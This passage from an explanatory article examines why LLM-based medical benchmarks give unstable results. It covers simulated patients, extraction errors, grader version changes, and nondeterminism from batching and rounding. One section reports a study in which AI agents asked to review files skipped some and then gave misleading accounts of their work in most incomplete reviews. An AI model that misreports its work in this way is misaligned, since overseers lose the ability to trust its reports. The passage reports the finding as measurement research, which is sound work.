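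The grading method mattered even more than the number of graders. Giving the graders MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, instead of a general 0–5 scale, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material. When Anand instead asked the graders which of two answers was better, the interaction effects almost vanished and the ceiling reached 0.986. This estimate came from just 11 systems, but even the bottom of its uncertainty range, 0.934, was above every ceiling for the 0–5 scale. In these comparisons, though, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

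These results are encouraging for benchmarks that fix one grader and ask it an easy question, such as whether two names refer to the same disease. They don't show whether fixing a simulated patient works as well, because comparing two finished conversations can't undo the effect of what the patient volunteered in one of them. Only experiments that swap simulators can measure σ²_as for a simulated patient.

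### When the extraction model misreads one doctor more than another

Extraction models can produce the same kind of error, and here the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the evaluated model really reached the right diagnosis. Let *s* be the share of those right diagnoses that the extraction model passes on correctly, so that they earn the mark. Let *f* be the share of wrong diagnoses that earn the mark by mistake, for instance because the extraction model picked the right disease out of a list of possibilities. (These letters have nothing to do with the subscripts above.) The right diagnoses contribute *a·s* to the reported accuracy and the wrong ones contribute (1−*a*)·*f*, so

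reported accuracy = a·s + (1−a)·f

Suppose model C is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and model D in 780. C hedges, as in "the tablets may well be responsible, though reflux is possible", and the extraction model correctly extracts 95% of its right answers. D ends with a single named diagnosis, and the extraction model correctly extracts 99% of its right answers. For both models, 5% of wrong answers are scored as right.

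| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Right answers credited (s) | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong answers credited (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Reported accuracy | 76.0% + 1.0% = 77.0% | 77.2% + 1.1% = 78.3% |

The worse doctor model scores higher, 78.3% to 77.0%, even though both models were tested with the same pinned extraction model. Testing them on a million cases would make these scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

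If *s* and *f* had been the same for C and D, the reported gap would have been the true gap multiplied by (*s*−*f*). With *s* at 95% and *f* at 5%, a 2-point lead would have shrunk to 1.8 points, but C would still have been first. The order can reverse only if the error rates differ between the evaluated models, and a small difference can be enough. In this example, D ties with C if the extraction model correctly extracts 97.3% of D's right answers and 95% of C's.

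A builder who checks an extraction model by hand should therefore check a separate sample for each evaluated model, because an overall figure of "97% correct" can occur in both the harmless case and the reversal. With separate estimates of *s* and *f*, the builder can recover the true accuracy as (reported accuracy − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), though errors in those estimates carry over into the result.

Chen found a real example of unequal errors in τ-bench, where AI agents serve simulated customers and a program, not a language model, checks the result. The program compares the shop's database after the conversation with the one the correct actions would have produced. It produced that second version by carrying out the correct actions in the same database, and it did not undo them afterwards. Chen's set-up took its score in a separate step after the conversation, when the database already held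 the right answer.

All four agents were scored with the same faulty check. Correcting it lowered their overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 33.6 points and Qwen3.7-Plus only 24.5. DeepSeek had ranked first by a negligible 0.3 points, and after the correction it was 8.8 points behind Qwen. The faulty check never failed an agent that should have passed, so *s* was 1. Chen's figures imply that *f* was about 0.94 for DeepSeek and 0.91 for Qwen. With *f* this high, even equal rates would have reduced the gap to well under a point, and a small difference between the rates was enough to rank the weaker agent first.

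### Samples that researchers treat as fixed

The variance formula assumes that the simulators are a sample from a larger set, which makes them a *random* factor. A factor is *fixed* if the study already includes every version of it that matters. A single study can contain both kinds. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its raters and writing tasks as random and its two task types as fixed. The raters and tasks are random because they stand for many others that the test's users might have chosen.

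"Fixed" has a different meaning here than in "fixed component". If a builder uses the same simulator for every evaluated model but wants conclusions about simulated patients in general, the simulator is a fixed component but also a random factor with a sample size of one.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the resulting mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Barr and colleagues recount that language researchers at the time treated the people in their experiments as a sample, but not the words or sentences. Clark argued that words, like people, have idiosyncrasies. If people read one list of words faster than another, the researcher has learned something about those lists, but needs further evidence before claiming anything about the kinds of word they represent.

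*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) shows that the usual analysis of brain-imaging data supports conclusions only about the specific materials tested. For example, it can support the claim that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", but not that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Almost every researcher would choose the broader claim as a paper's title. Westfall and colleagues reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 had used a sample of materials to support a broader conclusion. They knew of no such study that had treated both people and materials as samples.

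The mistake makes researchers too confident, and collecting more data of the wrong kind makes them more so. When Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderately varied materials, the correct analysis gave standardised effects 17% smaller than the usual analysis did for 16 participants and 64 items, and 67% smaller for 64 participants and 16 items. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, had earlier found that tests treating only people or only items as a sample could, in extreme cases, give at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

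A benchmark builder who calculates an error margin only from the spread across cases makes the same mistake. In the invented example above, with one simulator and 400 cases, that method gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for the difference between two models, so a 6-point lead looks secure at nearly three standard deviations. Including the interaction effects raises the standard deviation to 4.7 points, and the lead could easily be due to the choice of simulator.

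### Can the simulator be part of what the benchmark measures?

A builder may reply that the benchmark's target is performance with this particular simulator. If so, there is no larger set of patients to generalise to, and A's 6-point lead with simulator 1 is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

The reply is statistically sound. If the simulator is a fixed factor, the interaction effect moves from the error into the quantity the builder wants to measure. In Kishore's artificial data, with four wordings and three graders, the same ratings give a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 if the graders stand for capable models in general, and 0.98 if those three are the only graders of interest. Kishore accepts the higher figure "only for the narrower claim" about what this panel judges, not what any capable grader would judge.

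Some uses need only the narrow claim. A developer might test each new version of a model with the same pinned patient to check that nothing has broken. A drop in the score is a good reason to look at the transcripts, even if other simulated patients would not have produced one. A rise is harder to interpret, because the new version may be a better doctor or only better suited to this patient.

Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* defines a factor as fixed if it must stay the same for the research question to keep its meaning, and random if it can vary without meaningfully changing the question. Suppose a published benchmark ranks A ahead of B, and another team replaces the simulator with an equally convincing one and finds B ahead of A. The benchmark's builders have treated the simulator as fixed if they accept that the other team measured something else, and as random if they see the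 result as a challenge to their ranking.

Most builders of medical benchmarks would probably see a problem if their results applied to only one simulated patient. They describe those results as evidence about taking a history or reaching a diagnosis, not about talking to Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 0.7. If Kyung and colleagues had chosen Gemini to play their patient instead, they would hardly have said that they were studying a different skill. Westfall and colleagues quote the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who wrote in the 1960s that many studies of language have "little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the materials used. The same criticism applies to a ranking of doctors that holds for only one simulated patient.

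A better version of the reply accepts that the simulator is a sample from a set of possible simulators, but disputes which others belong in that set. Kishore makes this distinction for marking instructions, treating a rewording that adds a new criterion as a different instrument rather than another version of the same one. Likewise, a simulator that reveals the tablets in its first reply is a faulty patient, and if swapping it in changes the ranking, that is no evidence against the original. Anand's two ceilings for MT-Bench show how much depends on which simulators are included. Builders who make this argument need to say in advance what makes a simulator acceptable, and then try more than one that qualifies.

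Averaging over three pinned simulators cuts the first term of the variance to a third, but three are too few to estimate the variation among simulators in general with any confidence. For such small samples, Kishore advises either reporting wide intervals or treating the panel as fixed and limiting the claim to those simulators.

A panel also does nothing about faults that all its members share. If every simulator mentions the tablets without being asked, the results can agree across simulators and the estimated interaction effect could be zero. Kishore built a shared fault into the artificial data by making all three graders reward longer answers more than human raters did. Reliability was high and agreement with the human raters met the usual standards. The bias showed only when Kishore compared the difference between grader and human scores with answer length. Choosing simulators from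 different developers may help a little. Among five open-weight graders, Anand found about twice as much disagreement between model families as within them, although mixing families did not reduce the number of graders needed.

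## Repeating the same run

The simplest way to measure run noise is to run a benchmark twice without changing anything. If the scores differ, the cause may be chance or an unannounced change in one of the components. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for a grader or simulated patient that has changed.

### A hosted grader in May and June

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied how a grading model's preferences shape an AI agent that learns from its verdicts. The agent chose among 11 strategies for answering, such as working step by step or starting from first principles. In each round, it wrote one answer with the chosen strategy and one with a standard strategy. GPT-4o picked the better answer, and a program then adjusted the chosen strategy's weight, which determined how often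 the agent chose it later.

Liu trained the agent first on text tasks and then on visual tasks (described to it in words), and compared its final weights with those from training on visual tasks alone. The *coupling coefficient* is the size of the difference between the two sets of weights, divided by the size of the visual-only weights. Zero means that the earlier training had no effect on the final weights, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

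In May 2026, eight runs gave an average coupling of 1.176, and every run was above 0.7. In June, Liu repeated the protocol with the same dated model version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and got 0.000 in all eight runs. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and Liu concluded that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update" by OpenAI.

Another plausible explanation is that api2d, the reseller Liu used to access GPT-4o, passed the requests to a different model or returned faulty replies. The exact zeros are also suspicious. The agent picks strategies at random, so two rounds of training should end with slightly different weights even if the grader has no strong preferences. The weights would be identical if the agent never received a usable verdict and so never updated them. In a separate calibration test, GPT-4o's results showed no variation in the weights and zero accuracy, and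 Liu excluded them as a data artefact.

On 27 June, Liu tried the same version of GPT-4o through another intermediary and again found strong coupling, with averages between 0.99 and 1.25 in three tests. Liu reasonably takes this as confirmation that the May effect was real. But the result also weakens the case for a silent update, because OpenAI would have had to change the model and then reverse the change within weeks. A fault at the reseller or in Liu's own software seems at least as likely.

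In either case, a result disappeared while the grader's name and date stamp stayed the same, and a benchmark builder couldn't tell why from the records. When a provider announces a version change, builders at least know when to look for a difference. To detect unannounced changes, they could send a hosted component the same saved inputs every month, calling the provider's API directly, and keep the raw replies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI also supplies a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes, but promises only "mostly consistent" output even with a fixed seed.

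Hosted graders can also be quite consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review sets of files and checked whether they admitted to skipping any. A hosted Claude Opus 4.8 classified the agents' reports on 774 incomplete reviews. When the team sent it the same text eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. The share of misleading reports was 80.4% in the main results and averaged 81.1% across resampled verdicts, so random variation in the grading hardly affected the overall figure. This test can't show whether the grader will give the same verdicts next year.

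### The same weights from two providers

Smyth and colleagues also tested open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. They fixed the provider for each run and switched off automatic fallback. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 50 times on Baidu's service and 50 times on Novita's, with the same tasks and agent software.

The file sets contained planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm. DeepSeek missed 61% of them on Baidu and 42% on Novita. It opened every file in 14 of the 50 runs on Baidu and 19 on Novita. The gap in missed defects was much smaller for Qwen3.8-27B, which missed 42% on Alibaba's service and 38% on Novita's.

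The 19-point gap for DeepSeek may partly be luck. The five tasks contain 15 defects, and each provider's figure is based on 150 checks. If those checks were independent, the gap would be more than three standard errors. But an agent that skips half the files can miss several defects at once. If the defects in each run were always found or missed together, the gap would be less than two standard errors. Smyth and colleagues warn about this dependence but still consider the differences between providers large enough to matter. DeepSeek was the model being evaluated, but a simulated patient run through two providers could vary in the same way.

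Providers of the same open-weight model can differ in several ways:

- **Quantisation.** This is the compression of weights that Gumus used for the 4-bit grader. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some providers may serve versions with 8 bits or fewer without clearly saying so.
- **Context window.** This is the amount of text that the model can take in at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers offer different context lengths and different variants of the same models. A short window could cut off the start of a long consultation.
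- **Instructions and templates.** A provider may use a different chat template or add its own *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. One open model on the French site needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably with the others.
- **Software and hardware.** Providers use different chips and serving programs, and group users' requests differently.

Most providers in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* charged close to the developer's official price, so price does little to distinguish them. Fixing the provider, as Smyth and colleagues did, prevents a benchmark from switching between providers' set-ups halfway through, but the provider can still change its own set-up.

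### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Running the model locally removes the reseller and the provider. With the temperature at 0, which engineers call *greedy decoding*, the same question should always get the same answer, but it often doesn't.

Differences between repeated runs start with rounding. Most models calculate in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives a sum just large enough for the total to round up to about 1.0078, the next number after 1 that BF16 can store. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

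A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. A *kernel*, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip (GPU), divides this work among the chip's many cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example with lists of four numbers. When there is only one list, the kernel may give two numbers to each of two cores and then combine the subtotals. When there are four lists, it can keep both cores busy by giving each core whole lists. The first list contains the same numbers in both cases, but the chip adds them in a different order.

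The number of lists depends on the *batch size*, which is how many requests the server is processing together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason why greedy output varies. It points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result every time if the batch stays the same, even though many people had blamed the variation on the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish their work. The batch depends on what other users are doing on a busy service, while on a builder's own machine it depends on how many consultations are running at that moment, which changes as some finish before others.

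The number of GPUs matters too. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs each calculate part of a sum and the software combines the parts. Moving from two GPUs to four changes how the numbers are grouped.

These differences are tiny and usually don't change the chosen token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models 50 times at each of several batch sizes and measured how much the token probabilities varied. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, where several tokens are plausible, varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift can change which one ranks first.

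Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

### Twelve hardware settings

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this changes benchmark scores. They ran four models on mathematics and programming questions with greedy decoding, using every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They tested all 12 combinations in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and the finer-stepped FP16, and in the much more precise 32-bit FP32.

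The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before answering.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
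| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

FP16 usually fell between the other two. The figure of 9.15 amounts to fewer than three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger test, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point for all four models. That is enough to reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores, but too little to make a weak model look strong.

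The generated text varied much more than the scores. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, over 90% of the responses diverged across the settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of these differences evidently didn't change whether the final answer was right, or the changes cancelled out in the score.

These are small models from 2024 and 2025, but newer models have the same rounding problem if they use the same number formats. Rounding should affect a single reply from a simulated patient less than it affects pages of reasoning, because a short reply has fewer chances for a near tie. But a consultation contains many replies, and Yuan and colleagues did not test conversations.

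Yuan and colleagues found that smaller batches tended to make the probabilities less stable, while Fu and colleagues found the opposite. Their setups may explain the disagreement, since Fu and colleagues used one GPU and varied the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues used two or four GPUs and compared fixed settings. Until someone resolves it, a builder has more reason to keep the batch size constant than to look for a safe size.

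Calculating in FP32 is one solution, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also offer LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

### Fixing the order of addition

Another solution is to use *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used them to generate 1,000 identical texts about Feynman.

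Kernels that can't adapt to the workload are slower, and estimates of the cost vary widely:

- In Thinking Machines Lab's own test in 2025, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version.
- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a free program for running open-weight models.
- *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that needed deterministic output to a batch of ten ordinary ones cut the output of the whole batch by 56%.
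- Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on recent large models.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reported a delay of only about 1.8% with custom-built kernels and a fixed set of software.

The models, chips and kernels differ, so these figures don't show a trend. Zhao and colleagues also offer a faster method. Their system processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. It produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels.

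A small benchmark may need none of this, because the batch size never changes if a team sends its own server one request at a time. This wastes most of the chip's capacity, but it is practical for a study as small as Kyung and colleagues' 108 consultations. Larger benchmarks need to run many consultations at once.

The two best-known free programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic serving through a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. It works on NVIDIA chips from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips, whereas earlier versions required an H100 or newer. The tested models include Llama 3.1 and 3.2 but not Llama 3.3, which Kyung and colleagues chose for their patient, though untested models may also work.

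Builders should check deterministic mode with their own model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared, bit by bit, the scores a model assigns to every possible next token when the server processes the same text in different ways. It tested two configurations of each program's deterministic mode, four in all. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores matched every time in three of the four configurations. With Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test.

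One of those tests is especially relevant to conversations, because a server may keep its calculations for the earlier turns in memory, or discard them and process the text again later. Qin and colleagues compared scores calculated while the model was writing a reply with scores recalculated from the finished text. In one SGLang configuration, the scores matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons, even with Llama. Most mismatches at this level would not change the chosen word, but they show that removing the effect of batch size doesn't remove every source of variation. In Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, the scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

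Even with a deterministic mode, Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the weights, sampling settings, type of chip, software and division of the model across GPUs are the same. A laboratory with a different chip could install everything correctly and still get different transcripts.

### How one word changes a consultation

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an AI agent as a loop in which the model's output leads to an action, and the outside response to that action becomes part of the model's next input. In a simulated consultation, each model supplies the other's input, so a small difference in one reply affects everything that follows.

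Suppose the simulated patient is the man whose cough comes from his blood-pressure tablets. On Monday, the evaluated model asks whether the cough has changed. The simulator writes "It has got worse" and then has two almost equally likely next words, "at" and "since". Rounding makes "at" slightly more likely, so the man says the cough has got worse at night, a detail that isn't in his case file. The evaluated model then asks whether he coughs more when lying flat and whether he gets heartburn. It never asks about his medicines, and it diagnoses reflux.

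On Friday, the same simulator receives the same question while the server is handling a different number of consultations. This time it ranks "since" highest, and the man says that the cough has got worse since his last check-up. The evaluated model asks what happened there, learns about the new tablets and makes the right diagnosis. After the first reply, both models are reading a different conversation from Monday's, so their later words would differ even without further rounding differences. The extraction model also receives a different transcript, and the case scores 1 instead of 0.

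Changes like this can raise or lower a case's score, so a benchmark's average should move much less than any single result. That would fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that most texts changed while accuracy on the larger test varied by about a point.

Pinning the simulated patient can't prevent all differences between runs, because even a perfectly deterministic simulator gives the same reply only if it receives the same conversation. If the evaluated model is hosted, its opening question may differ by a word from one day to the next, and the patient's reply may then differ too. Benchmark builders who test hosted models can therefore promise similar average scores, but not identical transcripts.

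### What to pin

Rosenthal's six items, from the weights to the host, are a good start, and the evidence from repeated runs adds several more. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't control the software around the model, such as the rules for reading its output or retrying after a timeout.

| What to fix and record | What could change otherwise |
|---|---|
| Exact weight files | The same name may later refer to different files |
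| Quantisation, and the number format used for calculations | A compressed copy may behave differently, and low precision makes near ties less stable |
| Tokenizer, chat template and system prompt | The model may receive a different string from the same messages |
| Case prompt, context limit and any rule for shortening the conversation | The patient may lose earlier turns |
| Temperature, top-p, reply length, reasoning mode and seeds | A software update may change any setting left at its default |
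| Serving program, its version, and its kernel, caching and batching settings | The order of addition may change |
| GPU type, number of GPUs and maximum number of simultaneous requests | The order of addition may change |
| Rules for reading replies, retrying, timing out and ending the conversation | One slow or badly formatted reply may end a consultation early |
| For a hosted model, the provider, fallback setting, dates and any version code | Requests may reach a different set-up under the same name |

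A different chat template or a heavily compressed model could make the patient more talkative in every conversation, and repeating the runs would not correct that. Different GPUs or batch sizes mostly add noise, which repeats can reduce. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 at a temperature of 0.7. The standard deviation of its average AIME'24 score across settings was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. A team that can't match the original hardware should still match the template and quantisation, and run each case several times.

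### The case against a single deterministic run

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic output is the wrong goal, because a single greedy run shows only one of the many replies a model could give. They distinguish three kinds of repeatability: *bitwise determinism*, where every run is identical; *distributional reproducibility*, where individual runs differ but each kind of outcome keeps the same frequency; and *semantic stability*, where the wording may change but the meaning or result does not. They would prioritize the last two.

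Their objection applies strongly to simulated patients. Suppose that in 2% of sampled conversations the man with the cough mentions his tablets before anyone asks. A single greedy run will probably not show this fault. With 100 sampled conversations, a builder has about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once.

This is a good argument against relying on one greedy run, but not against deterministic software. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a user can set the temperature above 0, give each request its own seed, and get varied but repeatable replies. A builder could run each case with 20 seeds, report the average and the spread, and later replay a conversation in which the patient gave away the answer. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is extremely valuable for finding faults in software.

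Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend several sampled runs with error bars if a team has the resources for them, and FP32 if it can do only one greedy run. For a simulated patient, sampled runs are usually better, because real patients vary their phrasing and a doctor's score shouldn't depend on one near tie between tokens. But running 20 seeds reduces the run noise, not the interaction effect.

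## Re-scoring the same transcripts with a different model

Rerunning a consultation can change the questions, the answers and the grading at once. To isolate the grading model's effect, researchers save the transcripts and give the same text to a second grader. Any difference in scores then comes from the graders, including random variation between runs of the same grader. The same method works for extraction models but not for simulated patients, because their replies are part of the saved text.

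### New versions of three open-weight graders

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the effect of replacing an open-weight grader with its successor. They used three pairs of models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They pinned every version by its revision hash and fixed their main analyses before collecting each stage's scores. The graders scored 348 proposals for machine-learning research, drawn from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. Forty-eight of the proposals served as *anchors*, a fixed set for comparing graders that included 12 sound proposals and 12 with known flaws.

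Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. The table shows the results for the proposals outside the anchor set.

| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Pairs of proposals with tied scores | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly zero) | 26% | 39% |
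| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It wrote a different justification for each one, so it had still processed them. When the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones, so the problem was in turning an assessment into a number. Changing the temperature barely helped, but rewording the instructions cut the share of anchors with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%.

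The same version worked much better at grading code. Only 31% of the 48 pieces it graded received the most common score, and it separated correct from faulty code almost as well as its predecessor. A check on one task with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a grader will do on another task.

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise between runs. When each version graded the proposals a second time, Mistral Small 3.1 changed 38% of its own selection. Replacing the grader added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, beyond the average noise of the two versions in each pair. Mistral's 59% turnover is also unreliable, because when nearly all scores are tied, the tie-breaking rule determines most of the top 30%. In a later comparison on 220 proposals, turnover was about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma. The ranking therefore seems to have changed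 most for Gemma, whose average score hardly moved.

### Origin, direction and resolution

To explain these differences, Zhang and Yang describe a grader's score as

score = g(w·z + b)

Here z is the grader's list of assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w is the weight it gives each. The offset b shifts every total by the same amount, and the function g turns the total into a mark on the scale. A new version of the grader can change any of these.

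A change in b shifts every mark by the same amount and keeps their order, so a conversion table can translate old marks into new ones.

Changing the relative weights alters the scale's *direction*, the mix of qualities it rewards. Suppose a grader marks two consultations for history-taking and manner. Doctor A gets 8 for history and 4 for manner, and doctor B gets 5 and 8. If history counts for 70% of the total, A leads by 6.8 to 5.9. If a new version of the grader counts history for only 40%, B leads by 6.8 to 5.6. No conversion table based on the old totals can correct this, because it would have to give an old total of 6.8 a lower new mark than an old total of 5.9, and other consultations with the same two totals might need the opposite.

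If g becomes nearly flat, the scale loses resolution, and consultations of very different quality get the same mark. Conversion cannot recover these differences because the marks no longer contain them.

The new version of Mistral distinguished less finely between proposals, while Qwen's scores mainly shifted up or down overall. Gemma's shift depended on the quality of the proposal: the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These shifts largely cancelled out in the average. Even for Qwen, a straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. Giving both versions the same background facts didn't close the gaps, so better information alone doesn't explain them.

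Before anyone adopts a new version, Zhang and Yang recommend a check that takes about 200 grading calls on anchors of known quality. It has three steps:

1. If the new version gives more than half the anchors one score, or barely separates sound work from flawed, don't use it.
2. If the order changes more than it does when either version repeats its own grading, keep the old version or regrade everything.
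3. If only the average has moved, convert the old scores.

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data. Two later tests on hosted graders produced sensible verdicts, but the anchors understated one of the shifts. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on 220 ordinary proposals. A team whose result falls near a threshold should therefore grade a larger sample before deciding.

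A team that saves a copy of an open-weight grader can choose when to upgrade, but the upgrade may cause as large a break in its scores as a provider's update could. Switching to another developer's model usually causes a larger break. Across 12 pairs of models from different developers in the same study, 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed.

### Five version changes in an essay audit

Sunkavalli's study of essay grading shows the same problem with hosted graders. Twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer ones, marked 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Before collecting data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version would become stricter or more lenient while its agreement with human marks stayed about the same. Anyone who monitored only agreement would miss the change.

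Agreement in the table is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and gives larger disagreements more weight. The last column gives the 90% confidence interval for the change.

| Older and newer grader | Change in average mark | Change in agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
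| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance could plausibly explain. But agreement also clearly changed in four cases, and the data couldn't establish that it stayed the same in the fifth, so the results refuted the prediction of silent drift. They also show no steady trend towards strictness, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next.

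Monitoring agreement could therefore reveal many version changes, but it is a poor measure of a grader's severity at any one time. All 12 graders' marks had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with human marks, yet their average marks differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points more generously than the human reference, and Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points more harshly.

If a leaderboard had graded its first ten entries with Sonnet 4.5 and the eleventh with Sonnet 4.6, the eleventh would have scored about 133 points lower because of the change in grader. Adjusting each version against 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of this false decline. The adjusted graders were still inaccurate, because they disagreed with people about individual essays. Across the panel, subtracting each grader's average bias reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

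Regrading a small fixed sample can reveal such changes. With 20 essays, a test comparing each essay's old and new marks had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. The 19-point Opus shift needed about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli used every model through one hosted platform, so a shift could come from the weights or from the provider's software. Zhang and Yang pinned the weights, which rules out the provider's software as an explanation for their three pairs. During the audit, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts, so that grader has no English results. A saved local copy of a grader would avoid this problem.

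### Telling a changed grader from a changed product

When scores fall and the transcripts are new, either the evaluated system has got worse or the grader has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a way to tell these apart for a company that monitors an AI product continuously. The method relies on items that people have already graded and that never change:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 human-graded items as anchors. The current grading model grades them all, and the team records its average gap from the human grades.
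2. As new outputs from the product arrive, the team has the grader mark a sample of them. For every five new outputs, it also has the grader mark one randomly chosen anchor again.
3. A program keeps a running measure of the evidence that the grader's gap from the human grades has changed.
4. Another program looks for a fall in the scores of the new outputs.
5. If the anchors raise an alarm before the new outputs do, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, the team blames the grader. If only the new outputs raise an alarm, it blames the product.

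The method works because a change in the product can't affect the anchors, so any change in their marks must come from a change in the grader.

The evidence in step 3 is a number that starts at 1. After each anchor, the program multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g), where g is the latest gap between the grader's mark and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q is the average gap recorded at the start. The program uses only earlier results to choose λ, which sets how strongly each gap affects the evidence. This version tests whether the grader has become stricter, and a second one with the sign reversed tests whether it has become more lenient. If the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the evidence ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Li's main test runs both versions for each of five marking criteria, ten in total, so the chance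 of any false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitoring lasts.

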